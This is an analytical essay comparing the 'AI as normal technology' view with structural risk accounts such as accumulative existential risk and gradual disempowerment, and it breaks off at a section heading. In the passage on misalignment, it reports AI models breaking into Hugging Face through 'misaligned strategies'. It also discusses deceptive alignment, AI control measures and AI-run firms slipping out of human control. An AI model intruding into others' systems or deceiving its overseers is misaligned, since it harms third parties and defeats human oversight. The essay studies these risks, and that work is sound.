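# Common ground between AI-as-normal-technology authors and structural risk theorists

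## What the two camps say about AI and society

Two groups of researchers see the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) in the companies that sell it, the competition between them, and the governments responsible for restraining them. Their focus differs from the best-known warning about AI, which is that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, might escape its makers' control. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". They expect its effects to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and to depend on how institutions handle it. Structural risk theorists study the harm AI can do by changing incentives, power and competition among many actors, even when no system malfunctions and nobody intends harm.

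The camps differ over how severe the harm from AI could be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect damage of a kind industrial societies have known before. Several structural risk theorists fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Atoosa Kasirzadeh warns of "accumulative" existential risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their co-authors warn of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each.

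### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Ezra Klein, the New York Times columnist, called it "extremely influential" when he interviewed Narayanan for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change.

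The prediction depends on distinguishing four stages that people tend to lump together as "AI progress." Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Invention, in their usage, is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require new kinds of firm, new social norms and new laws.

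Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even invention, seemingly the least constrained stage, has limits. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but more papers need not mean more new ideas. Researchers crowd around popular approaches, as they did during the decades when the field neglected neural networks, and hardware costs and growing secrecy among companies also slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument about social effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still determine how quickly those effects arrive.

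Innovation is slow because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through repeated rounds of driving and data collection, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could expand each round. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it sector by sector. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy often requires trials on real people, and societies probably will not let anyone expand these trials without restriction, nor do the authors think they should.

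Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which 40% of American adults reported using generative AI, which produces text or images, in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The survey paper described this adoption as faster than that of the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive, while anyone can open a free chatbot now and then. The figures are more than two years old, but the distinction between trying a tool and reorganising work around it does not depend on them.

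AI spreads most slowly where mistakes hurt people. With colleagues, the two authors had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own trials but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the infection. The example supports the claim about testing, but it also shows that a faulty product can reach patients despite the limits on how fast AI spreads.

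Factory electrification is the essay's main precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power did not show up clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, described the mechanics in more detail. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, from which gears and belts carried power through the building. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, and gained little. The gains came after they saw that electricity, unlike steam, could go wherever they needed it, which let them lay out the floor around the production line. That change required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

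Narayanan compares AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to a new generator in an old engine room, because firms try them as drop-in replacements for employees. In the keynote he renamed the final stage "adaptation" and claimed that it takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, where workers took up AI coding tools early. "AI as Normal Technology" explicitly assumes that AI will follow electricity's timetable. It treats AI as similar enough to past technologies for the established patterns to apply unless specific evidence points the other way.

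### From capability to loss of control

Slow diffusion would give institutions time, but that time is of little use if humans eventually lose control of AI anyway. In discussing control, Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the word "intelligence", which they find too vague to reason with, and instead distinguish between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have far more power than their distant ancestors, who had much the same biology, because of knowledge and tools.

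In the feared sequence, rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, which leaves two places to intervene. Because people who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, they focus on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, so that even a very powerful system would do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by preventing rising capability from giving AI systems more power. On a podcast excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan argued that power depends on the environment where people deploy a system as well as on the system itself, and that "that environment is something that we control".

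The means are mostly familiar from engineering. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives a program or employee access only to what the task requires. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a threshold. Auditors can examine a system before and during use, and monitors can call in a person when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose alignment, but they doubt that it can be relied on, especially against misuse. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from someone phishing for passwords, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them. Spam filters and browser warnings catch the attack later.

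In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce their argument to the claim that a long causal chain links gains in AI capability to effects on society. Benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, so there are many points along the chain at which to intervene. They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

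Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems, is the hardest test of this reasoning. Many in the field expect it to lead almost automatically to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superintelligence. (Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply.) Narayanan disputed that inference in his keynote, arguing that a medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, which no amount of laboratory computation can replace. But he said the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes future impacts look very different from past ones, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

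The argument is weaker in its assumption that "we" control the environment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mainly market forces, supported by regulation, to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also describe a constant temptation to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. In 2026, Narayanan went further and argued that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI was aligned. He thinks policy and politics can prevent this, which is a judgement about institutions that facts about AI models can't confirm.

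### Misalignment as a "speculative" risk

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user although nobody has misused it. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would strike the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but only because they did not know its orbit precisely, and further measurement resolved the question. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10% is mostly describing how open the future is, and more observation is unlikely to settle that.

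In the classic story of catastrophic misalignment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the story ignores how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Deceptive alignment is a harder case, since a deceptive system would behave well during testing and do harm only once it had enough power. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it.

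"Speculative" in this sense describes the kind of uncertainty, not its size. A 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid YR4. Astronomers also agreed on how to measure an orbit, whereas there is no agreed way to measure the chance of catastrophic misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in their discussion of policy, where they write that research can reduce uncertainty but that evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences between the two worldviews.

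Misalignment has caused non-catastrophic harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and chiefly to a research model that the company used only internally. The episode is in tension with the claim that risks arrive at deployment, unless letting a model act on other people's computers counts as deploying it.

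Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks become "far more important" than catastrophic ones such as misalignment, because systemic risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. By systemic risks they mean large-scale social harms such as rising inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. They cite the overcrowded cities and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. They favour policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm while keeping its core functions, over nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They see a rough similarity between their priorities and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but say that their own concern is "simply about the current path of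 capitalism" and that the result is unlikely to be existential.

### Structural risk

Structural risk theorists would recognise much of that list, which they come to by asking how harm happens. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe began with the usual division of AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on a single agent, the careless engineer or the malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing that one agent would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

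Structural risk theorists use the European railway system of 1914 as a historical example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped turn defensive decisions into a world war. If so, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as their engineers intended, though historians still dispute how much they mattered.

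Nuclear deterrence is the main example of structural risk from AI. It depends on each state's confidence that it could survive a first strike and retaliate. AI might undermine that confidence by helping a rival process enough data to track submarines and missiles that were previously safe. A state that feared for its weapons would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI could therefore raise the risk of a war in which no AI system was used. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. Narayanan and Kapoor do not address it, because they exclude military AI from their essay as a subject that needs deeper analysis.

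Social structures also influence AI, and both pairs of authors discuss Uber as an example. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite later investigations which showed that the car had detected the victim in time to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Career and market pressures had therefore helped cause an apparent accident. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Uber later had to sell its self-driving unit, partly because of its poor safety. They see the case as an example of a market, backed by regulators, punishing recklessness. The two readings are compatible, because the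 penalty came after the death. Such a penalty is less reassuring when the harm leaves no chance to try again.

The camps' expectations diverge more sharply on relations between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that legislatures, agencies and courts can change firms' incentives within a country, but that no comparable authority governs states. They still think cooperation is possible, and cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect states to race each other into unsafe use of civilian AI, because a country that regulates badly suffers most of the accidents itself. The same is true of nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons.

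The term "structural risk" is loosely defined. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, separates the claim that AI risks have structural causes from the claim that structural risk is its own category, and warns that such a category would have vague boundaries. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* makes the broader claim that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Its author adds that the term does not exclude risks from out-of-control AI. If rival companies cut corners on safety and released a system that nobody could control, the cause would still be structural. A structural risk theorist can therefore worry about both rogue AI and institutions.

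In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian classifies structural risks by whether they begin with a feature of society or with an AI system. Commercial or geopolitical competition, for example, can lead a developer to release a model before testing it properly, while a new AI tool can let people carry out an attack they previously lacked the expertise for. Kilian puts feedback loops in a separate category because they can turn manageable problems into escalating ones. For example, China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, distrust grew, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. The restrictions then encouraged both a black market and faster Chinese chip-making.

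In Kilian's account, trust, power and incentives drive all three categories and operate at every level from the individual to the world. A government that distrusts a rival's restraint (trust) may rush untested AI into its defence systems (incentives) and so shift the military balance (power), which gives the rival new grounds for distrust. Kilian's map helps trace such connections but gives no way to tell a loop that ends in disaster from one that settles down, and Kilian proposes simulations and scenario exercises as the next step. The paper also describes a slower change in which officials and firms hand over decisions a little at a time because each handover saves effort, and the range of choices people consider narrows. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect human work to shift towards specifying and supervising what AI does.

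Kilian, too, compares AI with electricity and the personal computer. The paper compares it at greater length with fossil fuels, whose spread powered the Industrial Revolution, polluted the air, expanded the arms industry and steadily raised atmospheric carbon dioxide. That took well over a century. A technology can spread slowly enough for people to foresee its effects and still do damage they cannot easily undo, so the normal-technology argument about speed is not enough on its own to dismiss concerns about lasting harm.

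### The objection to the word "normal"

Some critics who do not fear superintelligence also dislike the phrase "normal technology", because it can make present harms sound acceptable. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from November, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which attacked AI products that do not work as advertised. Watters does not think the products now work, and suggested that the public may merely have become used to the deception. Watters also thinks the phrase evokes a familiar story in which technology moves inevitably towards "progress", and contrasts that story with the historian David Noble's account of the corporate and military interests that shaped industrial automation in post-war America.

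Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this more than a year earlier, in the September 2025 guide, where they wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology, and chatbots were already producing surprises such as "AI psychosis", a name for harm associated with chatbots that flatter their users. They thought unpredictability made AI a more serious challenge for institutions, and they regretted not having said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. In an ideal world they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but they kept "normal" to distance themselves from writers who treat AI as an exception to history.

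This answers the charge of complacency better than the charge about progress. The authors reject technological determinism, and most of the systemic risks they list are abuses of power. They also want AI to spread. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticised people who defend existing professions and rules for their own sake, arguing that such people stand in the way of "technology-enabled societal progress". Watters would ask who decides what counts as progress.

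In the same announcement, Kapoor and colleagues called institutions an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. Structural risk theorists study how competition and distrust distort those institutions, and some doubt that reform will come before the damage is permanent. Both camps therefore seem to locate the danger in institutions, which leaves open what they still disagree about.

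## Two scenarios of institutional failure without a rogue AI

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group have each described how institutions could fail permanently without any AI seizing power. Kasirzadeh imagines a society that grows fragile and then collapses. Kulveit and his co-authors imagine an economy and a state that keep working, perhaps more efficiently than before, while people lose their say in what either does. Narayanan and Kapoor have responded to the first scenario by name, but their response fits the second less well.

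### Accumulative existential risk

Researchers commonly treat discrimination, misinformation and the loss of privacy as "social" or "ethical" risks that are limited in scope and can be repaired, and reserve "existential" for what a superintelligence might do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not think hers were "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that harms like those Gebru studies could cause the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears.

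Kasirzadeh borrows her definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who adds that it must be a "single decisive event". In the usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, enormous event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, ordinary AI harms that build up, followed by "a triggering event", are enough to cause a catastrophe. One of her models for the build-up is climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems trivial, but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

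She explains the mechanism using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A disturbance starts small, for example as an error in one AI model. It spreads along connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. It then grows, either because each system builds on flawed output from the last or because the effects loop back and strengthen their cause. For instance, a government that increases surveillance of its citizens may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes state abruptly.

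Kasirzadeh uses the same method to distinguish her hypothesis from the usual one. A paperclip-making superintelligence would disrupt every part of society from a single source, and each computer it captured would help it capture the next. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt only some parts of society. The harm adds up because every disruption reduces society's capacity to correct itself. She draws the process as a zigzag because societies partly recover from individual shocks even as they become more fragile overall.

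Her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040, when AI agents run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. MISTER stands for the harms that have built up by then: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI systems tailor propaganda to individual readers and adjust it to their responses, until rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals link household devices into networks that attack power and communications, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships monitor their populations, and people who feel watched censor themselves.

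By 2040, automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. World trade has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, each with its own technology and financial system.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets, already destabilised by AI, collapse. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems that made small, tolerable errors in calm conditions now make larger ones in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too absorbed in crises at home to respond together, regional conflicts grow into wars, and irreversible collapse becomes a real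 possibility.

The earlier harms matter in this scenario because each removes a means of recovery. People who distrust every message are unlikely to follow official instructions in a blackout, and a government facing riots has little help to offer its neighbours. In Kasirzadeh's account, society collapses when a shock arrives after accumulated damage has left it unable to correct itself.

The scenario is less convincing as an illustration of how small that shock could be. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could set off the cascade in an already fragile society, but an attack that blacks out parts of three continents would be a disaster for even a resilient society. This makes it hard to tell how much the earlier years of damage contributed to the collapse. A better test would subject a resilient society and a fragile one to the same attack and compare their recoveries. Kasirzadeh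 recommends simulations to refine the hypothesis and leaves locating the critical threshold to later work, so nobody can yet say how close a real society is to it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its rulers think of them. This is the paper's answer to the objection that new technology has usually made people better off, so AI should not make them lose control of their civilisation.

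*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, distinguishes implicit alignment from explicit control. People use explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, on purpose. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's dependence on people and operates whether or not anyone intends it. AI could weaken both, because consumers without wages would have little to spend, and voters would have less to bargain with if their government no longer needed their work.

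The change would affect the economy, culture and the state at once. Firms that replace workers with cheaper machines undercut firms that do not. AI systems replace human artists and even human companions, so fewer of the ideas and stories in circulation come from people. As the state comes to depend on taxes on AI profits, it has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation.

People might use their influence in one system to defend their position in another, for instance by voting for laws that protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from automation to use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion, and they expect the resulting policies to make those companies richer still. Governments may also use AI to shape culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise.

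The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Competition will push decision-makers to use that alternative, and those who refuse will lose their place to those who accept.
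4. Once institutions no longer need people, voting, consumer choice and other explicit controls will be too weak to keep those institutions serving people.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state will speed one another up, so people will be unable to use one system to repair another.
6. People will eventually be unable to win their influence back, and the loss will be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

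Much depends on the second premise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes the challenge as keeping humans in control when AI outperforms them "by an increasingly wide margin, in essentially all domains". If even a few important roles still required people, the people in those roles would keep some leverage, though it might do little for everyone else.

None of the premises requires misaligned AI. Even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted, competition could still lead operators to hand over control. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, the copy of Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim that nobody would know what to do even if the technical work succeeded. The commenter cited corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. Corrigible AI would certainly help people who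 wanted to change course and could not, but it would help less if an owner would lose business by correcting the system.

In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale harms from AI, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) had already told a story that depends mainly on the third premise. Companies adopt an AI assistant for managers, who find it can do nearly all of their work. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most of the workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance. Companies that insist on human staff fall behind, partly because automated firms strike deals faster and prefer to trade with each other.

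In Critch and Russell's "production web" scenario, automated firms in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin supplying one another in a closed loop that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone is sure the companies are not serving humanity, the factories are too well protected to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies go on to deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Because the early years are good for almost everyone, there is never an obvious moment to object. Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning beyond the economy to culture and the state, where people might otherwise have organised a response.

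By October 2026 the thesis had reached a general audience. Shaun Raviv's CBS News article, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, opens with the digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI were releasing, and its summary quotes a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS that many people feel powerless because a solution would take "a whole-of-society approach". A day later, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the CBS article and focused on personal habits, such as students letting a chatbot think for them.

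This framing is easier to recognise from daily life, but it shifts the emphasis from institutions to individuals. Someone who refuses every AI assistant still has an employer, a bank and a government that all face pressure to automate. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about that pressure, which personal restraint does little to reduce.

### Threat actors, capitalism and competition

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list systemic risks that include inequality, surveillance, the decline of democracy, entrenched bias and discrimination, massive job losses in specific occupations, worse working conditions, the erosion of social trust and a polluted information environment. The list covers most of what goes wrong in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. The main exceptions are cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss separately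 as misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the resemblance, but object that Kasirzadeh's account relies "to a large extent" on threat actors such as cyberattackers. They instead blame the current path of capitalism, and they doubt that the result would be existential.

The point about threat actors applies to Kasirzadeh's scenario but less to her hypothesis. In the scenario, criminals, propagandists and bioterrorists cause several of the harms, and someone attacks the power grids. But the unemployment, inequality and unstable markets don't require a malicious actor. The governments that spy on their citizens fit Narayanan and Kapoor's own fear that organisations will use AI to advance their own interests. Kasirzadeh's definition requires only a triggering event, so a solar storm or a faulty software update could replace the attack, and the rest of the cascade could unfold in much the same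 way.

This objection does not apply to gradual disempowerment, which needs neither an attacker nor a shock. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only Kasirzadeh in this passage, although Kulveit and colleagues had published three months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor's other two points, about capitalism and severity, are relevant to gradual disempowerment, however.

Blaming capitalism and blaming competition are often two ways of explaining the same event, though the first sounds more political. A company that replaces its staff to raise profits usually has rivals doing the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also reason from competition elsewhere in the essay, where they doubt that a person could review and approve every decision an AI makes. They expect that the reviewer would end up approving decisions without scrutiny, or that a less safe system would outcompete the reviewed one. This is the third premise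 of gradual disempowerment applied to one safeguard.

One difference between the two accounts is who gains. Under capitalism, power moves from the many to a few winners, such as the owners of AI companies. Other people can identify these winners, and a government can tax them or break up their firms. In gradual disempowerment, the few may lose power too, because an owner who overrules profitable decisions by machines will fall behind one who does not. The bewildered board members in Critch and Russell's story were once among the most powerful people in their world. Observers could tell the two accounts apart by checking whether executives and ministers still make important decisions or merely approve them.

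Competition also exists outside capitalism. A country that abolished private ownership would still have rivals abroad and could still be under pressure to automate its army and ministries. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "current path" suggests that capitalism could take a better one, and they give examples. American garment makers once competed by neglecting fire safety, and meatpackers by neglecting clean food and safe working conditions. Steamboat, mining and aviation companies competed in similar ways. In each industry, these practices harmed other people, and companies stopped competing this way once regulators made them bear the consequences.

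Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of that history. Their fifth premise implies that AI companies may gain enough influence over government to prevent similar reforms. The regulators of the meatpacking industry answered to voters who ate the meat, some of whom worked in the plants. If firms and governments came to need those voters less, reform might be harder to win. So the disagreement is largely about whether the state can stay independent of the firms it regulates, and blaming "capitalism" rather than "competition" does not settle that.

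### What would make the loss permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before and people rebuilt them. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as the modern world, where a failure in one region can quickly reach all the others, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but trade and daily life largely recovered from it, so Kasirzadeh still needs a reason why survivors of a collapse could not rebuild. The wars at the end of her scenario might be that reason, but then the danger depends heavily on how destructive they are.

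Gradual disempowerment comes with a more specific explanation of permanence, in which people lose the means to push back without anything having to collapse. Workers can force concessions by striking when their employer needs them, but a strike accomplishes nothing at a factory that runs without workers. Dependence then makes the loss harder to reverse. Critch and Russell compare humanity to certain ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. In the best ending to their story, people shut the production web down but suffer decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine.

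Both camps cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell note that people were able to step in and undo the damage, but warn that this may not always be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the crash led to new curbs on automated trading. In 2010 regulators still had authority over the exchanges, and nobody depended on the algorithms for food. The crash supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence only while both conditions hold.

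Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent for systemic risks, the Industrial Revolution, has a similar limit. They observe that socialism rose in response to it, but that response had force partly because factories could not run without the people who were protesting. The precedent is much less reassuring if AI replaces people in almost every role. If it does not, there is little reason to expect the loss of human influence to be permanent.

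Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking systemic risks are unlikely to be existential come from the rest of their essay, not from a separate argument. They do not expect AI systems to become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, which amounts to rejecting the second premise. They also expect the errors of poorly supervised systems to discourage firms from giving up too much control. Much of the dispute over permanence is therefore about whether AI will make people unnecessary, which depends on evidence about jobs and on how far capabilities advance.

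Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. They decline to predict what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, saying, "We do not know." Structural risk theorists can therefore accept the median forecast and still worry about a worse outcome that is less likely or further off.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to describing such an outcome themselves. They consider a company so powerful that its carelessness "might take down civilization with it", such as one whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device. They agree that this is possible, but reply that the concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident. Yet they also list concentration of power among the harms that fall below catastrophe. By their own account, then, at least one of those harms could grow into something worse, which is close to what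 Kasirzadeh argues.

Slow adoption gives people time to object, but it also does not guarantee that they can turn back, because institutions can become dependent on AI in the meantime. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, accepts a central part of the normal-technology argument, that AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and agrees that this protects against a sudden takeover for now. But Skorburg expects most routes to reliable AI to involve rebuilding human work around what AI does well, and worries more about that than about a rebellion. Such rebuilding can be hard to reverse. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own precedent, factory electrification, owners who had redesigned their factories around electric power could not easily return to steam.

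### Facts, thresholds and risk factors

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Short of extinction, a loss must be both permanent and drastic to qualify. Whether it is permanent is a question of fact, though waiting can never fully confirm it, while how drastic it must be is a matter of judgement. Suppose that in 2100 people live long and comfortable lives on the output of automated companies, and hold elections that change nothing of importance. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an existential catastrophe if people could never undo it. Someone who reserves the term for extinction or the collapse of civilisation would not, even if they agreed with Kulveit and colleagues on every fact about that world.

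Usage also varies in public debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others mean something broader. In August 2025, Duvenaud told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80%, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. This is very different from predicting that everyone will probably die, so his figure is not directly comparable with estimates of extinction. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is more hesitant. It describes the process as "potentially constituting an existential catastrophe" and notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is.

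Ord's definition requires a decisive event. Kasirzadeh's blackout might meet this requirement, since historians could name the day when everything failed. Gradual disempowerment would not meet it, however badly it ended, because it has no such day. That seems a good reason to reject the requirement, since the people living with the result would be no better off for having reached it slowly.

Changing the definition would bring Kasirzadeh closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. She allows for a weaker reading of her hypothesis, which she calls accumulative *catastrophic* risk, and they could accept much of that version without changing their list of harms. Changing the definition would do less to reconcile Narayanan and Kapoor with Kulveit and colleagues, because that disagreement is factual. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary and therefore able to fight back, while Kulveit and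 colleagues fear they will not.

A writer can also connect present harms to catastrophe without claiming that they lead inevitably to it. Critch and Russell describe racism, misinformation, election interference and other injustices as "risk factors" that affect humanity's ability to "function and survive as a healthy civilization". They make this point while arguing that a single misaligned system is not the only source of extinction risk, although they do not mention extinction in that sentence. A risk factor raises the odds of a bad outcome without making it likely, as high blood pressure does for a stroke. Critch and Russell do not estimate how much these injustices raise the odds, so Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with them and still consider an existential catastrophe unlikely.

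The idea is useful even without a number. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. If Critch and Russell are right, protecting elections and reducing discrimination would also make a catastrophe less likely, so people who fear one would have their own reasons to support that work.

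## Whether the economy will go on needing human work

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in almost every job. If employers still need people for part of the work, those people can still bargain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect employers to keep needing people, in jobs that consist largely of telling AI what to do and checking the result.

### How people could lose their hold on the economy

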